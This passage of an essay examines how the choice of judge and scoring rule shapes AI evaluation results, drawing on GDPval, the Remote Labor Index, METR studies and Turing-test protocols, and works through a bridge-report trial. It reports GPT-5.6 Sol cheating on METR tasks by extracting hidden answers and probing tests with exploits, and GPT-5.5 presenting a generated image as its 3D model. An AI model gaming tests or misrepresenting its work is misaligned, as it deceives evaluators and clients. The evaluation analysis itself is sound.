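3. It also exceeds the freelancer's work in overall quality.

Three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Clients face a slightly different question, because they may accept work a little worse than a good freelancer's, especially if it arrives the same day for a tenth of the price. The scale has no clear place for such work, which corresponds to the "usable but weaker" category that made up nearly half of GPT-5's losses in GDPval. The automation rate may therefore be lower than the share of work that clients would pay for.

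When the test came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. About 18 per cent of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the results in July, put Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 15.8 per cent to anywhere between about 12 and 21 per cent.

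Some of the increase came from better support for the models. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work, as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Clients also benefit from this kind of critic, but it makes the results less directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

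Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4 per cent of the verdicts, but nearly all the work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of the work at random would agree 94.2 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from a separate exercise in which evaluators compared two AI systems' work and could also call a tie. They agreed 57 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and rarely chose opposite winners. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as the work improves and the decisions become harder.

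The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. It then tried the judge on two models it hadn't seen:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One floor-plan project suggests why the judge was too generous. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show the 3D model it had built, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. An evaluator can catch this by opening the 3D file in the right program, but the automated judge could not reliably operate such software. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may help a developer compare versions, though a client deciding whether to accept the work needs the actual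 rate.

### Maintainers, reviewers and authors

In programming, automated tests can check whether code works. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of problems from open-source projects, scores models this way. But a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to adopt, have to keep working with the code afterwards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR, which studies what AI agents can do, adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. If a model passes the tests on 60 per cent of problems, and maintainers reject half of those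 solutions and all that fail, only about 30 per cent of its solutions are ready to use.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't do better work, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a change after reviewers comment on it. The agents date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so the share may be different for newer ones.

Peer reviewers do a similar job for science, and some evaluators submit AI-written papers to see whether reviewers will accept them without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that peer review is overstretched and partly random, and that many reviews are poor. Randomness matters most when an evaluator submits several papers and announces only the one that was accepted. If reviewers accept 30 per cent of worthless papers, an evaluator who submits three has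 a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers also see only the paper, which makes it hard to tell a real experiment from an invented one, as described earlier.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two good but unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers' own authors, who knew the questions well, graded the results. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results.

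An author who has spent months on a question knows which approaches fail and which findings are trivial, and can notice when an agent has answered an easier question instead. That makes her a far better judge of the research than a reviewer who spends an afternoon on it, but she may undervalue an approach unlike her own. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that could answer 30 per cent of such questions would still fail on both about half the time. The result is still good evidence that these agents could not do such research reliably.

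### Why the scores differ so much

| Judge | What counts as a pass | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's graders | Work at least as good as a professional's in a blind comparison | GPT-5.5: 84.9% (2026) | Finding out what the client wants; revisions |
| Remote Labor Index evaluators | Work as good as a freelancer's that a reasonable client would accept | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% (July 2026) | Contact with the client; teamwork |
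| Maintainers of software projects | Code they would adopt | About half of the code that passed tests (agents from 2024–25) | Revisions after comments |
| Authors of the original research | A satisfactory answer to their question | None of two (July 2026) | Blind comparison with other researchers |

These numbers come from different models doing different work, so we can't use them to rank the judges by strictness. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval and 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. This is a better comparison because the model is the same, though its tools may have differed. The pass marks are also similar, since both tests accept work at least as good as a professional's.

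That leaves the difference in tasks as the most likely explanation. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work such as video, web design and 3D models, which is harder for current models. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks.

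Project length may not explain the difference in results, although the average Remote Labor Index project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task. Win rates in GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A third test, APEX-Agents, has tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent. However, its makers had adjusted the tasks to make them hard for models.

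The effect of the judge is easiest to see when two judges look at the same work, as three of the studies above allow. Maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed automated tests. Human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index accepted between a third and a half as many projects as the automated judge. GPT-5 scored 39 per cent in GDPval, but would have scored at least 82 per cent if the experts had only had to find its work usable. Changing the judge or the question changed these results by a factor of two or three, whereas GPT-5.5's two scores differ by a factor of more than thirteen.

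This is only a rough argument, because a judge's effect depends on the work. A strict judge and a lenient one will agree about an empty file but not about a slightly clumsy animation. Brand and Burnham also say little is known about how the experts in these tests compare work, and whether they think like a paying customer or go by superficial features. Researchers could properly separate the effect of the judges from that of the work by having GDPval's graders judge Remote Labor Index projects blind, and having the Index's evaluators judge GDPval's tasks.

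### Instructions, follow-up and the cost of checking

All these tests leave out part of the job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model a complete brief and all the files it needs, but a real client may forget to mention something important, such as a gas pipe on a bridge. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

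The model also can't ask questions or respond to complaints. Grades could therefore underrate a model that would have fixed a small fault in five minutes if asked, as METR's maintainers might have done. They could also overrate a model that produces a good report but can't explain it. The Remote Labor Index also excludes jobs that depend on talking to clients, such as tutoring, or on working in a team.

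Then somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional saves by letting the model try first, reviewing its work, and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough. If $H$ is the time the professional needs to do the task, $R$ the time to review the model's attempt, $M$ the model's own time and $w$ its win rate, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

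Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves ($H$) and 109 minutes to review a model's output ($R$). GPT-5 finished a task in four or five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a professional, and had a win rate of 39 per cent. If a professional reviews GPT-5's output and redoes the task whenever it falls short, she spends an average of about $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o was quicker than GPT-5 but won only 12.5 per cent of the time, so using it would have slowed her down.

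By this formula, a model has to win more than about 27 per cent of the time ($109/404$) before it saves any time. At GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9 per cent, the professional would work about 2.3 times as fast, if the other times stayed the same. Even a model that won every time would make her only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still have to review each piece of work. To save more time, she would have to review faster, check only some of the work, or stop checking.

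The formula is too pessimistic in one way, since she could often repair a weak report instead of starting again. But it also assumes that she recognises bad work. GDPval's graders had a professional's version to compare the work with, and so did the Remote Labor Index evaluators, who took only 11 minutes on average. A client who commissions a bridge report has no second report to compare it with. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

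A client pays for the AI's attempts as well as for checking them. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to \$150 per project. If a client tries Fable 5 first and it succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, she saves an average of $0.158 \times 633$, or \$100, in freelancers' fees, assuming that the projects it completes are worth as much as the others. An attempt that uses the full budget therefore costs more than it saves on average. The projects it completes may also be worth less than the others, since in the original study Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of their total value.

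### The employer who hires without knowing

Employers see much of what these tests leave out. They give vague instructions, change their minds, ask for corrections and find out months later whether the advice was any good. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested making employers the judges. To pass his employment test, a machine has to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and he measured progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably. His lecture slides present this test alongside Turing's and list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

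In Nilsson's test, the machine doesn't have to hide what it is or imitate a person. But the test covers a much broader range of work than GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, which both leave out physical work such as cleaning.

*Economic Turing Test* summarizes a proposal by Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An employer contracts an agent for a particular job for one or three months and learns only afterwards that it was a machine. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once machines could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

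Weighting jobs by pay instead of counting them equally can make a big difference. Imagine an economy with nine clerks who each earn \$30,000 and one surgeon who earns \$300,000. A machine that passes for every clerk can do nine of the ten jobs, but those jobs account for only 47 per cent of total pay, just short of half.

Mann's test combines an acceptance test with an indistinguishability test, and the two can give different results. Suppose the employer guesses in the first week that her new analyst is a machine, because it answers every message within four seconds, but she likes its work and keeps the machine on. It is unclear from the summary whether the machine has passed. If the aim is to find out whether a machine can do the job, hiding its identity is useful mainly because it stops the employer's prejudices from affecting her verdict. Her decision to renew the contract then matters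 more than whether she was surprised to learn that the analyst was a machine.

A contract of one or three months gives the employer far more evidence than a single report, but it can still be too short to reveal rare mistakes. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in one task in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of making none in a three-month contract of 300 tasks. If it does make one, the employer may not notice, because a wrong load limit may cause no trouble for years.

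Employers also differ in how carefully they check work, so one satisfied employer is weak evidence about a whole occupation. A tester would need many employers for each job. Ideally, some of them would hire a human on the same terms without knowing the worker was human, for comparison, since some human contractors don't have their contracts renewed either.

Even a satisfied employer may have relied on the worker being accountable for the work, which a machine can't be. When an engineer signs a bridge report, her client can usually hold her or her firm responsible if the bridge fails, and she may lose her licence. A client who finds out at the end of the contract that the engineer was a machine has to find someone else to sign the next report. That person will probably want to read the report first, and may want to inspect the bridge.

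## How to choose a judge for an evaluation

Suppose an engineering firm sends out 400 bridge reports a year. One engineer drafts each report and another reviews it. The firm is thinking of letting a model draft the reports and sending them to clients without review, which would save about \$1,800 per report. It has to test the model first, which means choosing a judge.

### Starting from the errors

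The firm can begin by listing what might go wrong, who would be harmed, when anyone would find out, and what it would cost on average.

| Error | Who is harmed | When it surfaces | Cost | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing layout | The client's staff | The same day | \$200 | Any client |
| Wrong quantities in the list of repairs | The client, who has to renegotiate with a contractor | Months later, when work starts | \$30,000 | An engineer who checks the list against the inspection data |
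| Dangerously high load limit | People crossing the bridge | Years later, if at all | \$12 million | An engineer who recalculates the limit |

Clients are good judges of a report's layout, because they notice a confusing page at once and can send it back. But they can be happy with a report for ten years before a structure fails under a lorry and they learn that the load limit was wrong. The people most at risk from that error never see the report, so someone with the necessary skill and data has to check the limit for them.

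The costs also determine how many errors the firm can accept. If dangerous load limits were the only problem, dropping engineers and review would save money only if it added fewer than 1.5 dangerous limits per 10,000 reports, because $1{,}800/12{,}000{,}000 = 0.00015$. No affordable trial can show that the model's rate is so low, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 20,000 reports in a row without a dangerous mistake, which is fifty years' work.

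So an engineer should still recalculate every load limit, whatever the test shows. If that costs \$300 per report, the firm saves \$1,500 per report by leaving the rest unreviewed. If each report with wrong repair quantities costs \$30,000, the firm breaks even when the change adds five such reports per hundred ($1{,}500/30{,}000 = 0.05$). A trial can measure a difference of that size.

### What each choice does to the standard

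| Choice | What usually makes the test stricter | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experience in the task | Bridge engineers from outside the firm |
| Tools | Data and software for checking the work | Measurements, photographs and structural software |
| Time | Enough to repeat the calculations | Four hours per report |
| Questions | Freedom to ask about the work | Only after a verdict on the report alone |
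| Knowledge of the model | Examples of how models fail | A briefing, but no authors' names |
| Incentives | Rewards for finding faults | A bonus for planted faults found, less a penalty for false alarms |
| Number of judges | Letting any one judge reject the work | One per report, to afford more reports |
| Comparison human | A more skilled person, with help | The firm's engineers, after review |
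| Pass mark | A smaller permitted difference | Fewer than five extra faulty reports per hundred |

Some of these choices can also make a test easier. A judge who asks about a strange quantity may prompt the model to correct it, and the corrected report passes. Clients would receive the uncorrected report, so the firm's judges have to record their verdicts before they ask anything. Telling judges which reports the model wrote can make them stricter or more lenient, depending on their prejudices. If judges earn a bonus for every fault they report and lose nothing for false alarms, they will report faults that aren't there.

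Together, these choices can matter as much as the model. Rahimov and colleagues gave the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to judges in their simple and enhanced tests. When they told the model to act like a person, judges were right 18 of 41 times in the simple test and 22 of 31 times in the enhanced one. Without that instruction, judges were right 28 of 41 times and 27 of 29 times. The two tests differed in several ways, so a tester can't tell from these results which change is worth making.

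### Three protocols with written rules

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil \$20,000, to be paid to a charity, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a harder test. It is adversarial in that the judges do their best to expose the AI and the human participants do their best to prove that they are human. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, proposes a test of expert reasoning.

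| | The bet | The forecasting question | Feigenbaum's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three people whom a committee picks "using its best judgment" | People with an "expert-level understanding of contemporary AI" and of how it fails | "another Academy member in that particular domain of discourse" |
| Comparison humans | Three people the judges don't know | People with the same expertise in AI | Members of the US National Academies in the same field |
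| Length | Two hours per candidate | At least two hours | Not fixed |
| Pass mark | The computer fools two of three judges and ranks at least as human as two of the three people | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least a fifth of the people | One of three judges, each in a different field, cannot reliably pick the computer |

The bet's judges need no particular skill. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even through "the use of an external computer". Taken literally, this bars judges from using detection software, which did far better than people on the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games.

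With three verdicts, the result also depends a lot on luck. If a computer has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, it fools at least two of them 22 per cent of the time. The ranking makes passing harder and guards against judges who call every candidate human. But a session includes at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Ignoring the ranking, this computer would fool at least two judges in at least one of three trials 52 per cent of the time, and in all three only 1 per cent of the time.

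The forecasting question combines strict judges with a lenient pass mark. Suppose each judge talks to one AI and five people and then picks which one is the AI. A judge who guessed would be right one time in six. The AI passes if half the judges wrongly pick a person, even though the other half identify it, three times as many as would be right by guessing.

Its rules tell the human participants what to aim for, which Hill finds most tests don't do. Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. Hill doubts that detached truthfulness would help her much, and suggests that she could point out flaws in the machine's replies if she could see them. Participants who know how AI fails would be better at this, so choosing them makes the test stricter.

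If one of the fields were structural engineering, Feigenbaum's judges would be the only ones in the table who could be relied on to notice a wrong load limit. They may set problems and ask for explanations, as they might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the conversation to the field's jargon to keep the test about reasoning. Each judge needs several rounds, which Feigenbaum allows. If three judges each identify the computer correctly 90 per cent of the time but play only one round each, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one gets it wrong.

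Neither the bet nor the forecasting question had been settled by October 2025. Jones and Bergen's passes don't settle them, because their longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes. The median forecast on Metaculus for the adversarial test moved from 4 December 2028 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October, when the middle half of predictions ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Barnett (2020) asked about the bet itself in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 forecasters gave an AI an 85 per cent chance of passing in time. The chance was 52 per cent on a play-money market listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Some traders may doubt that anyone will organise a session under the official rules, which require at least 72 hours of interviews (24 for each of three trials).

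The firm can use subject experts as judges, as in Feigenbaum's test, and brief them on how AI fails. But its judges have to find faults, whereas the judges in all three protocols have to tell the human from the AI.

### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose judges identify the model correctly 55 times out of 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 65 per cent, so the result is compatible both with guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time, and with judges who are right 64 per cent of the time. It doesn't show that the judges can't tell the model from a person.

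Pass rules often mistakenly treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as a pass. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a protocol that the forum LessWrong rejected under its policy on AI-assisted writing, sensibly includes some panels made up only of people, so testers can measure how often judges "detect" an AI that isn't there. However, an AI passes unless judges flag it significantly more often than that. Recruiting fewer judges makes passing easier, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference.

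An equivalence test avoids the problem. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The tester can use a 90 per cent interval and still have at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a model, because the true difference can exceed the margin in only one direction.

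With a margin of ten percentage points, the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies between 40 and 60 per cent. If judges are right 55 times out of 100, the interval runs from about 47 to 63 per cent, so the model fails. If they are right 550 times out of 1,000, it runs from about 52 to 58 per cent, so the model passes, even though these judges are clearly better than chance. A tester who looked only for a significant difference from chance would have passed the model with 100 verdicts and failed it with 1,000.

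If judges really can do no better than guess, the number of independent verdicts needed for an 80 per cent chance of a pass is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false passes and the 1.282 from the 80 per cent chance of a correct one. A margin of ten points takes about 214 verdicts, and a margin of five points about 856. If judges are actually right 55 per cent of the time, the model is still within a ten-point margin, but showing it takes about 610.

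It is hard to justify any particular margin for an identification test, because nobody loses money when a judge recognises a model. The firm's margin follows from its costs. It can accept up to five extra faulty reports per hundred, and it doesn't mind if the model makes fewer faults than the engineers. It therefore needs to test only one direction, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. With $f_h$ and $f_m$ for the shares of faulty reports by humans and the model,

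$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[f_h(1-f_h) + f_m(1-f_m)]}{(\delta - (f_m - f_h))^2}.$$

If the model's rate and the engineers' rate are both 5 per cent, the firm needs about 235 bridges to prove that the model is worth using, each with one report by the model and one by the engineers. The model is still worth using if its rate is 7 per cent, but proving that takes about 770 bridges.

These numbers assume that the judges find every fault. Careless judges make equivalence easier to show, because the differences they miss aren't counted. If judges miss 30 per cent of faults in both kinds of report, a real difference of five points looks like 3.5. A firm that doesn't allow for this could approve a model that adds seven faulty reports per hundred.

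The firm can correct for this by reducing the margin to 3.5 points, but it then needs about 341 bridges. If careful judges charge \$600 per report and careless ones charge \$400, the original trial with careful judges costs \$282,000 and the larger trial with careless ones costs about \$273,000, a saving of only about \$9,000. The careless judges may also miss more of the model's faults than of the engineers', because they have less experience of how models go wrong, and the firm could not detect that with a simple correction for the average.

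### Panels

A tester can also combine several judges. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right

$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 84\%$$

of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time.

Real judges gain less from voting as a panel than independent judges would, because the same things mislead them. Suppose one report in five is so deceptive that every judge gets it wrong. A judge who is right about 87.5 per cent of the other reports is right 70 per cent of the time overall. If judges err independently on those other reports, a majority of five is right 79 per cent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 80 per cent. If most judges share a mistaken idea of how people write, a panel is wrong more often than a single judge.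 Jones and Bergen's judges were right only 27 per cent of the time about GPT-4.5 with its persona. If five such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 13 per cent of the time.

Five engineers from the same office may have learnt the same bad habits, and so may make the same mistakes. A tester can reduce shared mistakes by choosing judges who look for different things, such as one engineer who checks the steel and another who checks the concrete.

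Shared mistakes also reduce how much each verdict adds to the sample. If $m$ judges read each report and their verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 215 verdicts from five judges on each of 43 reports, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 98. This is why the firm's trial has one judge per report and spends the money on more bridges.

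When a panel judges individual reports, the rule for combining its verdicts also matters. Suppose three engineers each catch 70 per cent of faulty reports and wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound ones, and their errors are again independent. If the majority decides, the panel catches 78 per cent of the faulty reports and rejects 3 per cent of the sound ones. If any one engineer can reject a report, the panel catches 97 per cent of the faulty reports but also rejects 27 per cent of the sound ones. The extra wrong rejections may be acceptable for reports on load limits, but probably not for repair lists.

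### A scoring rule is also a judge

Even when software marks the work, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. That decision can change a result more than replacing one expert with another. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

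| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The two extremes differ by a factor of at least 24, with the same model and the same attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. One reason for the large difference is that the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, so a few verdicts can change the estimate enormously. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

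Cheating should count as failure when the question is whether the model did the task as instructed. But this may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To measure what the model can do, a tester should close the loophole and run the task again.

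The firm could run into the same problem. The model might find last year's report on a bridge and copy its list of repairs instead of working from the new inspection. If nothing has changed, the list is correct, and a judge who compares it only with the engineers' list will pass it. But the model would produce the same list if a beam had cracked since. The firm should therefore keep old reports away from the model during the test, or count copying as a fault. It has to choose before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer it prefers.

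### The firm's test

With these choices made, the firm can write down the whole procedure:

1. Pick 235 recent inspections at random, and have the model write a report on each from the same data the engineers used.
2. Put all 470 reports into the same template, remove names and editing histories, and shuffle them.
3. Give each report to one outside bridge engineer, who has four hours and the inspection data. No engineer sees both reports on the same bridge.
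4. Plant known mistakes in some extra reports, and use them to estimate how many faults the judges miss.
5. Count a report as faulty if its repair list would have to be renegotiated, or if the model copied it.
6. Stop reviewing everything but the load limits only if the upper end of the 90 per cent interval for the extra faults, corrected for those the judges missed, is below five per hundred.

The correction in the last step may mean that the firm needs more than 235 bridges, so it should estimate the catch rate early. It can also run a small trial first and stop if five or more of the model's first twenty reports are faulty. A model with a true fault rate of 5 per cent would do that badly in only about one in 400 trials, while a model with a rate of 40 per cent would do so in about 95 per cent of them. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI recommends a similar approach for benchmarks, putting out a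 few hard tasks as a "trial balloon" before building the rest.

A pass applies only to the model and the kind of bridge tested. After the firm stops routine review, it should still have an engineer check a random sample of reports, and repeat the trial when it changes the model.

### When a stricter judge is not worth it

One objection to stricter judges is that they will reject useful systems, which is certainly true in identification tests. Feigenbaum admits that a judge could easily tell an "ultraintelligent" computer from an elite scientist, because the computer would offer correct theories that no human had reached. The computer would therefore fail his test, even though it is the machine that scientists would most like to have. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in the journal *Science* that takes the objection further by moving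 away from the question of whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

The firm avoids much of this problem by asking its judges only about faults, so they have no reason to reject a report for being unusually good. But a model exactly as good as the engineers will still fail a trial with 235 bridges one time in five, which costs the firm \$600,000 a year in lost savings. Cutting the failure rate to one in ten takes about 325 bridges and another \$108,000. The extra spending is worthwhile if the model is sound and the firm expects to use it for at least two years. After a failed trial, the firm should look at the interval before giving up on the model, since the interval may show only that the trial was too small.

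Strict judges can also cost more than the answer is worth. In the same podcast, Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski says harder benchmarks cost more to build, but that this is fine if people care enough about the results. He expects the benefits to grow too as AI becomes more powerful. The firm with 400 reports a year would recover the cost of a successful trial in under six months. A firm with 20 would save only \$30,000 a year and need more than nine years to recover the cost. It would do better to keep reviewing every report, or to share a trial with other small firms that do similar work.

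Some work doesn't need an expert judge. If a bad report can at most confuse a client for an hour, costing \$200, a firm that saves \$1,500 per report can send the reports out and count the complaints.
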